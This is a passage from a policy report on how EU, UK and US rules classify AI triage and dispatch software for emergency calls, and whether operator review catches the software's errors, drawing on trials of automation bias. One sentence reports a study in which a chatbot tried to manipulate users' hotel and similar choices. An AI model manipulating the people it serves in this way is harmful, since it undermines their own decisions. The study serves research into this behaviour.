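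Condition (c) seems closer. It would allow software to flag a B as unusual for calls like this one, as long as the software compares the operator's code with past decisions and does not propose a new one. Any change would first need a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review, which an operator with 90 seconds for the whole call would struggle to provide. The form of confirmation that best protects her own judgement is therefore not clearly better placed than a pre-filled code to avoid high-risk classification.

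Auditing finished calls, which is how Seattle's fire department first used its AI, might fall outside the high-risk rules more easily. The Commission places a training simulator outside point 5(d) partly because it does not evaluate real-time calls, and the same reasoning could apply to an audit. A provider that relied on condition (c) instead could lose the exemption if the audit rated individual operators. In a recruitment example from the Commission, a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

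A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module transcribes the call, a second extracts symptoms and a third proposes a priority, the Commission assesses them as a single system. A procedural part can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into output that materially influences an individual case.

### The Commission's examples

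The draft guidelines apply these rules to several emergency tools. People make the final decision in most of the examples below, but the classifications differ.

| Tool | Who decides | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns urgency to 112 calls and routes responders | Not specified | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
| Listens to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Call-taker | High-risk | It helps classify the call by severity |
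| Alerts staff that a call waiting in the queue is life-threatening | Call-taker | High-risk | It separates life-threatening calls from others |
| Recommends where to send staff during a wildfire | Emergency staff | High-risk | It has a decisive role in where help goes |
| Transcribes unclear calls and identifies keywords | Call-taker | Outside point 5(d) | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
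| Interprets weather risks before a probable emergency | Analysts and a commander | Listed but exempt | It prepares for a later human assessment |
| Shows responders where casualties are and, for example, their temperature | Commander at the scene | Listed but exempt | It presents facts without evaluating them |

The live listening tool closely resembles Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts. It transcribes the call, compares it with data from past calls and helps the call-taker recognise a serious emergency. Seattle's prompts would probably be high-risk too if a European centre used them, because they classify calls as suitable for the nurse line.

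In the queue example, the software alerts a call-taker to a caller, and the call-taker decides whether to answer that caller sooner. The tool is still high-risk, even though it does not reorder the queue itself, because the Commission looks at the sorting that produces the alert. That sorting also matters for callers who get no alert, since they may wait longer while the call-taker deals with those who do.

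A provider's duties depend on whether its tool is exempt or falls outside Annex III altogether. A provider that claims the exemption makes the assessment itself, but it must document its reasons before selling the system, register it in an EU database and show its reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A provider whose tool falls outside Annex III has none of these duties, so the public may never learn that the provider considered whether the tool was high-risk.

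### Keywords on both sides of the line

The weakest distinction is between the listening assistant and the transcription tool, because both turn speech into text and look for keywords. Another of the Commission's high-risk examples, a police tool that extracts keywords from calls to prioritise them, does the same.

The best argument for the boundary is that only some of the tools assess the call for the operator. If a transcript highlights the words "chest pain", she still has to decide how serious the pain is, and she can compare the text with what she heard. The listening assistant gives her a conclusion about severity, based on a comparison with past calls that she can't repeat. The police tool is high-risk because it assesses urgency as well as identifying keywords. On this view, a tool's classification depends on whether it judges the call, regardless of whether it picks out keywords.

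But choosing which words to highlight is a judgement about what matters. The Commission says that a system which labels information as "useful" or "less useful" for a human assessment goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A transcript that highlights "pulled something" but not "grey" could steer an operator towards a slower code without proposing one. If a European centre used flags for terms such as "cardiac arrest", as Sumter County's system does, they would be close to the limit of what counts as a narrow procedural task.

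The line is defensible for software that marks words from a fixed list. It is much weaker for software that has learned which words predict a serious emergency and highlights only those, because the highlighting gives much of the same information as a severity score. A provider could switch between the two by changing how the result appears on the screen.

The treatment of transcription looks stranger when compared with welfare benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a benefits applicant and a case handler. The Commission puts this tool on the high-risk list but exempts it, partly because the case handler is present and can check the summary. Software that translates benefit applications is also on the list but exempt. The emergency transcription tool is not on the list, so its provider does not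 have to show that anyone can check the text, even though a missing "not" could do far more immediate harm on an emergency call.

The wording of the Act may explain some of this. Most of Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for a purpose, which can include a tool that only assists a person. Point 5(d) refers to systems intended to evaluate and classify calls, which suggests that the software must do the evaluating itself. The Commission notes this difference but does not offer it as the explanation. The explanation also fits the listening assistant poorly, since the Commission calls that tool high-risk because it helps the call-taker classify the call.

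The emergency and benefits examples are consistent on recommendations. Software that flags a benefit application as possibly fraudulent is high-risk even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny and delay. A tool that helps decide whether a healthcare application needs closer examination is also high-risk, even if a case handler makes the referral. Like the queue alert, both tools single out an individual before a human takes over.

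### Why a commander's confirmation seems to count

The weather tool interprets data on wildfire or flood risk to help people decide in advance where to place firefighters or flood barriers. The Commission exempts it because it performs a preparatory task for a prioritisation that human analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm. This exemption is harder to reconcile with the rest, since the wildfire tool is high-risk even though it also leaves the decision to people.

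One reading makes the two consistent. The Commission says that whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and its proximity to the final decision. The weather tool works before an emergency, and the analysts and the commander assess the situation between its output and any order to a crew, which would suggest that the tool is far from the final decision. The wildfire tool recommends how to allocate staff to contain a fire, which leaves people much less to work out.

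A call-taker also evaluates and confirms, so if a commander's confirmation helps to exempt one tool, a provider of emergency-call software could reasonably object that a call-taker's confirmation should help to exempt another. Having more reviewers is not a good answer by itself, because in the Swedish trial the software's marking changed many dispatchers' choices even though they consulted nurses first.

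The example makes most sense if human confirmation has little effect on whether the tool is high-risk. Even without the analysts and the commander, a tool that only reported that high winds would make fires more likely in a certain valley would provide general information. But if it ranked six fire stations by how many extra crews each should get, it would be making a recommendation, and the commander's signature would not make the ranking preparatory. The Commission's phrase "preparatory intelligence for the prioritisation of resources" could describe either output. The Commission could remove the ambiguity in the final guidelines by specifying what the tool may output and what the analysts have to assess for themselves.

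The casualty display is an example of where such a limit might lie. It can show that a patient is behind a wall and has a temperature of 34 degrees. But if it ranked that patient first for treatment, it would be doing triage, which the Commission says it must leave to others.

### A test of purpose, not of operators' behaviour

Classification determines which rules apply to a system, but it does not measure how often operators follow the system's suggestions. A system with the same purpose as the one in the Copenhagen trial would be high-risk, although the trial detected no effect of the alerts on recognition. A transcription tool would fall outside the high-risk list even if its mistakes regularly led operators to enter the wrong code.

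The Act applies stricter rules to high-risk systems in this setting because mistakes can lead to deaths. Even a useful system can make such mistakes, so the high-risk label doesn't mean that a system's influence is harmful.

A provider cannot cite an exemption as proof that its tool does not influence operators' decisions, because the exemption is based on the provider's own account of what the tool is meant to do.

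### The guidelines are a draft, and the rules start in 2027

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. It accepted comments until 23 July, a month later than first planned. In September, the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable.

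Even the final guidelines will not be legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. A provider that relied on the weather example to exempt a call-sorting tool would therefore take a considerable risk. The example is also provisional, and paragraphs 70, 71 and 108 all weigh against exempting such a tool.

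The high-risk rules themselves do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm COBALT, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, including point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under product-safety law, as some medical devices are | 2 August 2028 |
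| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only once its design changes significantly |
| Already on the market or in use, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The second row could matter for cardiac arrest alerts and similar tools, because software that assesses patients may legally be a medical device. If such a device meets the conditions of the product-safety route, the four-condition exemption does not apply, even if a person confirms its output.

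The last two rows could lead to different treatment of similar software. A public emergency centre that starts using a system in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to make it comply with the high-risk rules, unless a major redesign made the rules apply sooner. If a provider had designed a similar system only for private ambulance companies, those companies could keep using it indefinitely without meeting the rules, as long as its design did not change significantly.

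The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared that month and that the others were still in development.

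## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

Most of the laws and guidelines on human review require an operator to do more than confirm a suggested C by glancing at it and clicking "accept". Depending on the rule, she must be able to understand and reject the suggestion, have enough time to examine it, or reach the result by her own judgement. Some of these rules bind emergency centres directly. Others bind only American federal agencies or concern the makers of medical software, so for most centres they are mainly useful as comparisons.

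### The AI Act's duties for the provider and the centre

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act will cover emergency centres in the EU when the high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. They divide responsibility between the company that develops the software (the provider) and the emergency centre that uses it (the deployer).

The provider must design the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify ones for the centre to put in place. The choice between pre-filling a code and comparing codes after entry therefore matters legally as well as practically.

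As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly if the system makes recommendations.

Article 14's awareness requirement is weak. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. A provider could arguably meet the requirement with a warning in the manual, even if operators accepted as many wrong codes as before.

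Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is more demanding. A provider would struggle to argue that it met this requirement if a trial showed that operators let nearly every wrong suggestion through. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act has no such rule for emergency calls, where a second check would be hard to fit into 90 seconds.

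Article 26 requires the centre itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. The article doesn't specify whether these people should be operators or supervisors. Article 14 refers to rejecting the output "in any particular situation", which suggests the operator, because usually nobody else hears the call before the ambulance leaves. But a supervisor is better placed to notice that the AI has begun to make errors with a certain accent, so full oversight would require both.

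*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that an operator has authority over a call's code, but not that she can recognise a wrong code or has time to check for one.

The centre must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must tell its staff about the system. It must also inform the people whose cases the system helps to decide, although Article 26 doesn't specify when or how. Seattle's fire department didn't tell callers about its prompts. The centre must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a lawsuit. Pamela Hogan's estate, for example, settled with Seattle's ambulance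 contractor about four years after her call.

### The GDPR and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to emergency centres that handle patients' personal data. Separate rules cover police work on crimes. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The conditions for these exceptions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

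A priority code probably has a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, since the EU's data protection authorities give access to health services as an example. Whether the article covers the father's C therefore depends mainly on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

The data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let a centre avoid the article with a single click. Human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computed profile without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

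An operator who questions the caller and changes the code when the answers don't fit would probably pass this test. An operator with the same authority who leaves every pre-filled code untouched might still fail, and her centre would then need one of the exceptions. The father can hardly give explicit consent during a heart attack, so in practice the centre would need a law that authorises automated coding and protects patients.

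In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

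By analogy, a suggested C could itself count as the decision, even though an operator enters the code. The analogy is imperfect because the operator has spoken to the caller and so has first-hand information that the lender lacked. Also, if the centre runs the software, there may be no gap between two organisations. The ruling would fit better if an outside company produced the suggestions and the centre could not explain them.

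It is also unclear how to measure whether someone draws strongly on a score. This could mean that they usually give the same answer as the score, or that the score influences their answer. Operators who matched the AI on 91 of 100 calls but would have chosen the same codes without it would meet only the first definition.

The Court gave no figure. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding measures how often lenders' decisions matched the score, but it doesn't show how many of those applicants a lender would have refused without it.

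### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

British emergency centres have been subject to a different version of Article 22 since 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This writes into law a test much like the European regulators'. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, applies the same wording to police and other law enforcement bodies, but it covers only decisions that adversely affect the person.

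*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, explains that the old law banned decisions that fail the test, with exceptions, whereas the new law allows them with safeguards. This change largely excludes medical calls. According to Freshfields, the old restriction still applies to significant decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, including health data. A centre that wanted software to code chest pain calls would therefore still have a strong reason to ensure that its operators were meaningfully involved.

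For other calls, the safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for a human to intervene. These safeguards suit a refused loan better than an emergency. If the software gives a low priority to a caller reporting a gas leak, the right to contest that priority the following week is of little use.

The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", though it lets the government do so by regulation. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the Act does require anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. If the software estimates how likely the father is to be having a heart attack, the centre would have to consider how much that estimate contributed to his code. This is close to asking about the software's influence, but the Act doesn't require a trial to measure it.

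In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on the new test, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the requirements for employers. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, must have the authority to change it, and must be actively and genuinely involved. An operator would usually meet the first two conditions with any form of confirmation, even confirming a pre-filled code that she never reads, but the third condition excludes a token review.

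Many organisations seem not to meet the requirement for meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement it inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the regulator also studied more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, and found that they often relied on the tools alone without effective oversight. Employers can usually take days over an application, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain this.

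### American federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. The memorandum doesn't bind city or county centres such as those in Seattle and Sumter County, but it could cover an emergency line that a federal agency ran itself.

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it serves as such a basis in safety-critical functions of emergency services. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the classification merely by adding an operator who confirms each output. The risks OMB wants managed include those that arise when the people making a decision don't know how much AI has influenced it.

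An agency with high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. The agency must also train operators to interpret the output and provide human oversight "suitable" for the use. Someone not involved in developing the system must review the impact assessment. If the system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it, although OMB exempts small pilots and allows waivers. The memorandum requires tests that reflect real-world outcomes, but doesn't expressly require agencies to test whether operators catch the AI's mistakes.

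Human judgement can still affect the classification indirectly, because an output is not a principal basis if the decision rests on something else. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum by the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (Kupor, 2026), explains how this works for federal hiring. The memorandum doesn't apply to emergency calls, but its account of independent review is the most detailed among these American documents.

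Kupor calls the inquiry into whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision "functional, not formal". The output can be a principal basis even if a person formally approves the result. To show that it isn't, an official has to examine the applicant's documents, judge them against the requirements and use them to justify the decision. If the official only repeats the AI's reasons without checking the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact. The process should also ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents.

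That last condition comes close to requiring that the AI have no influence, but agencies are to demonstrate this with a written record. Written reasons are weak evidence of what someone would have decided alone. The pilots and police officers in earlier experiments gave unreliable accounts of their own decisions, and an official could likewise write honest, well-supported reasons for a choice that the AI had changed. Emergency operators would also find the method hard to adopt, because they have no file to reread and must rely on a caller who may be panicking.

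### When there is no time to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The fourth requires the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Unlike the EU's AI Act, this law can exclude a product from regulation partly because it allows human review.

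But the FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It also warns that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

The FDA guidance is not binding and has no dispatch example. It concerns software makers, so it affects an emergency centre only through the products the centre buys. The closest example is software that uses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a professional. FDA classes this software as a device. A cardiac arrest alert during a call looks similar, so it would probably not qualify for the exclusion.

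It could also fail the third criterion, which covers only recommendations to health professionals. FDA defines these as people whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. A nurse on a triage line qualifies, but a call-taker without medical training may not. Software that fails a criterion is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, and the maker of a tool that only sorts calls might argue that it has none.

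FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA staff gave one indication at a public meeting, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), saying that software predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours would fail the fourth criterion. A decision an operator must make within 90 seconds is presumably time-critical too.

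The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The second objection has some merit. In the pathology experiment with a countdown, time pressure slightly increased reliance on the AI, but experts switched from a correct answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown.

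FDA's position doesn't depend on the claim that urgency makes operators more biased. An operator who has 90 seconds for the whole call can't review the basis for a suggestion if she would need three minutes to read why the software suggested a C. Cooley is right that doctors make good decisions under pressure, but they can do so without having time to review the basis for a computer's suggestion.

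### Green's critique and the replies

The policy researcher Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight required. He argues that the policies therefore fail to protect the public and make flawed tools seem acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. They also help agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the harm these tools cause.

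Seattle's fire department offered this kind of reassurance when it stressed its operators' "ultimate authority" but didn't show how often the prompts were wrong or how often operators noticed. The department cited that authority instead of evidence, though this doesn't mean the prompts were flawed.

Whether Green is right depends largely on how badly people do at oversight, and the evidence is more mixed than his general claim implies. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County rejected mistaken labels more often than correct ones, and Dutch nurses made stroke triage safer by overruling their software. But these reviewers had advantages that many operators lack, such as family records or a doctor to consult. A narrower version of Green's argument also holds even if some people can oversee some tools, because a law that requires oversight without checking whether reviewers can provide it may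 still create false confidence.

One response to reviewers' fallibility is to design institutions that allow for it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux borrows from democratic government, which doesn't rely on officials being trustworthy. His principles include requiring reasons for decisions, making some decisions collectively and holding overseers to account. An emergency centre couldn't convene a panel for every call, but a panel could review a sample of confirmed codes each month.

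Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends interfaces that make disagreement easy, documented confirmation of AI recommendations, and audits of error patterns. The interfaces and audits would address known problems. Documented confirmation could become a routine click unless reviewers had to record their own judgement.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. For example, before a centre could count operator review as a safeguard, it would have to show that its operators catch wrong suggestions in the time they have.

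A critic could object that patients may lose a useful tool while the centre gathers this evidence. Even the randomised trial in Copenhagen was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. And if the AI prevented many more errors than it caused, it might be worth using even if operators never caught its mistakes.

The last point is sound, but it means the centre should defend the AI on its accuracy rather than cite the operator's final say. The delay need not be long, since a centre can start with recorded calls and then run a small pilot before it relies on operators to catch errors.

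### What an inspector could check

Some of these legal requirements would be easy to verify, while others depend mostly on what the organisation says about itself.

| Requirement | Evidence that could test it | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for six months (AI Act) | The logs | Very little |
| Authority to change the result (AI Act, GDPR, UK) | Whether the software accepts changes in both directions, and whether managers penalise them | How freely staff must be able to use it |
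| Effective oversight (AI Act) | How many wrong suggestions operators catch | The minimum share |
| No strong reliance on a score (SCHUFA) | A trial that shows some suggestions and hides others | How much reliance is too much |
| Time to review the basis (FDA) | How long the review takes and how long the user has | When a decision is time-critical |
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Questions to operators | Whether awareness leads them to catch more errors |
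| Independent judgement (federal hiring) | Written reasons | Whether the AI prompted them |

The last two rely the most on assertion rather than evidence. An operator can correctly describe automation bias in a training test and still accept a wrong code suggested by the AI an hour later.

Simulated calls would be a fairly inexpensive way to test whether oversight is effective. Suppose a centre put 50 wrong suggestions into such calls, mixed with many right ones, and its operators rejected 15 of the wrong ones. The estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The rate on live calls could be lower, because operators may be more alert in a simulation than at the end of a night shift. An inspector would also have to check how many right suggestions the operators rejected, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

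Even with that result, the inspector could not say whether the centre had passed, because none of these rules sets a minimum catch rate. The EU technical standards still in development for high-risk systems could set one, or at least require providers to measure and publish the rate.

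## When is operator review a meaningful safeguard?

Operator review is a safeguard if operators correct enough of the AI's wrong suggestions on live calls without replacing too many of its right ones with wrong codes. Several conditions make this more likely, such as having time to think and forming a judgement before the suggestion appears. Each has drawbacks in a call centre, and the evidence for some is limited. Most experiments on remedies tested other professionals or members of the public instead of emergency operators, and several remedies that sounded sensible had little effect.

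### How many errors get past the operator

Let W be the number of wrong suggestions and c the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions for which the operator still enters the right code. Then

residual errors = W × (1 − c).

If an AI makes 30 wrong suggestions, 6 errors remain when operators catch 80% of them, and 15 remain when they catch 50%. A more accurate AI can reduce errors as much as better review can. With operators catching only 50%, an AI that made 12 wrong suggestions would also leave 6 errors. Operators also add errors when they override correct suggestions. If the AI also made 270 correct suggestions and operators overrode 3% of them, they would add about eight errors.

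A centre can overestimate c by counting every rejected suggestion as a catch. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. Each person judged three cases with help from a supposed AI system, which contradicted the statements in the third. With the wrong assessment on screen, 25 people ended up agreeing with it, 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 must have chosen "medium". So 83% rejected the wrong assessment, but the catch rate was 39%.

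An operator may compromise in the same way. If a patient needs priority A and the AI suggests C, she might settle on B. Her log would show an override, but the patient would still get a lower priority than he needed.

Measuring c on people who have not seen the suggestion also overstates the protection, because operators have to catch errors with the wrong suggestion in front of them. In the Spanish experiment, about half of the participants gave their own judgement before the AI's assessment appeared. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of them were right unaided, but only 43.2% were still right after seeing its assessment. With 30 wrong suggestions, the first rate would leave about 10 errors and the second about 17.

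People who see an AI's suggestions can catch far fewer of its errors than their unaided accuracy would predict. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI got a quarter of the meals wrong. On those meals, people without the AI were right 49% of the time, while people who saw its suggestion with an explanation were right 8% of the time. At those rates, 30 wrong suggestions would lead to nearly 28 errors, compared with the 15 predicted from unaided accuracy. The drop would probably be smaller on a real emergency line, because operators know their work far better than these participants knew carbohydrates. But if a centre runs its AI in silent mode, with suggestions hidden from operators, and finds that operators were right on 80% of the calls the AI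 got wrong, that figure measures only their unaided accuracy, which may fall once they see the suggestions.

### A judgement before the suggestion appears

An operator who has already chosen a code can compare the AI's suggestion with it, but writing her choice down doesn't guarantee that she will stick to it. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment ended up right 43.2% of the time in the case the AI got wrong, compared with 34.2% for those who saw the assessment first. The difference was not statistically significant. Their second experiment had 260 people and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group were right in all three.

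Experts can have the opposite problem and ignore good advice from an AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the AI's results, those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the ones that differed from the AI's. They followed fewer of the AI's errors than the other eleven did, but also less of its good advice.

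For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, the results were:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Decided first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

Having operators decide first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At these rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The margins of error are wide, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the trade-off is plausible. A centre with accurate software could lose more than it gains from having operators decide first, unless the errors this prevents are more serious than the ones it allows.

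Whether the radiologists saw the AI's flag before or after deciding mattered most for less serious findings. When the AI flagged one of these, 76% of the radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the flag at once, and 65% if they decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Having operators decide before they see the AI's suggestion may therefore be more useful for chest pain that sounds mild than for a patient who has stopped breathing.

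Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage in having doctors decide before seeing the AI's opinion. Their 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. That difference could be chance, but the AI-first group did a statistically significant 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%, and the AI did at least as well by itself. When the AI is this good, seeing its opinion early may do more good than harm.

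Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's opinion can also take its advice selectively. In *From Tool to Teammate*, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion and fell in 12. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* likewise reports that doctors rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of kidney cases with the AI's help and 37.2% without it. The model alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors left many of its correct suggestions unused.

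It is uncertain how much time people lose by answering before they see the AI's suggestion. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image either way. The American doctors took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An operator who has to enter a code anyway would lose less time than those doctors did, because she needs extra time only when the AI disagrees with her.

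The AI's suggestion also has to be independent of the operator's judgement. Everett and colleagues noticed signs that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's analysis, despite instructions to analyse the case by itself first. If dispatch software receives the operator's code before it generates a suggestion, a matching suggestion may only repeat her choice. A centre should have the software record its suggestion first and keep it hidden until she has entered her code. Even then, the suggestion can't be fully independent, because the software will have processed her questions, as the Copenhagen model did.

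### Access to the caller and to unfiltered facts

A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary can't notice what it left out. If the software drops the word "grey" from the son's account, the operator has still heard it. A supervisor who approves the C from the transcript has not, and so may be a weaker safeguard than the operator, even if more experienced.

The field evidence fits this, although the two settings also differ in other ways. The Allegheny hotline workers, who could open the original family records, rejected mistaken labels more often than correct ones. The Swedish dispatchers, who had usually not spoken to the waiting patients, mostly followed the software.

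An operator on the phone can check an AI suggestion in seconds by asking the caller another question. Checking takes longer for someone who reviews the call later, because listening to a two-minute recording takes two minutes, while reading a summary takes ten seconds. If software moves a caller down the queue before anyone answers, an operator can't check the suggestion with the caller first.

### Enough time, and what forced reflection adds

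An operator needs time to notice a conflict between the suggestion and the call, ask about it and change the code. In the pathology experiment, a countdown made experts rely on the AI slightly more.

Designers have tried to make people use the available time by delaying or hiding the advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked for it, one asked for the person's own answer first, and one showed a "processing" message for 30 seconds. Across the three versions, the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% of people without AI. There was no detectable difference between the versions. Accuracy across all meals was practically the same as with ordinary suggestions (57% against 56%).

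One reason may be that these designs also made people rely less on the AI when it was right, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). A 30-second wait would also use a third of the 90 seconds an operator has for a medical call.

More recent tests are even less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A short, well-timed warning that they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no warning. The extra effort may have used up attention that people needed for the task. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study of decisions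 about mental health emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing failed to correct for a biased AI.

A centre is therefore better off giving operators extra time on the calls that need it than slowing every call. In a county with 80,000 calls a year, ten extra seconds on each would add 222 hours a year. If the software and the operator disagreed on 18% of calls, as in the earlier example, adding ten seconds only to those calls would take 40 hours.

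The delay to the patient matters more than the total delay, and a centre can avoid much of it by sending help at the more urgent of the two codes while the operator resolves the disagreement. Some crews would drive with lights and siren for the first minute or so before slowing down, which carries a crash risk, but no seriously ill patient would wait for the operator to decide.

Bringing in a second person would cost more. In the *Pulse of 9-1-1* survey, 74% of respondents reported unfilled positions, according to Built In.

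### Authority without penalty

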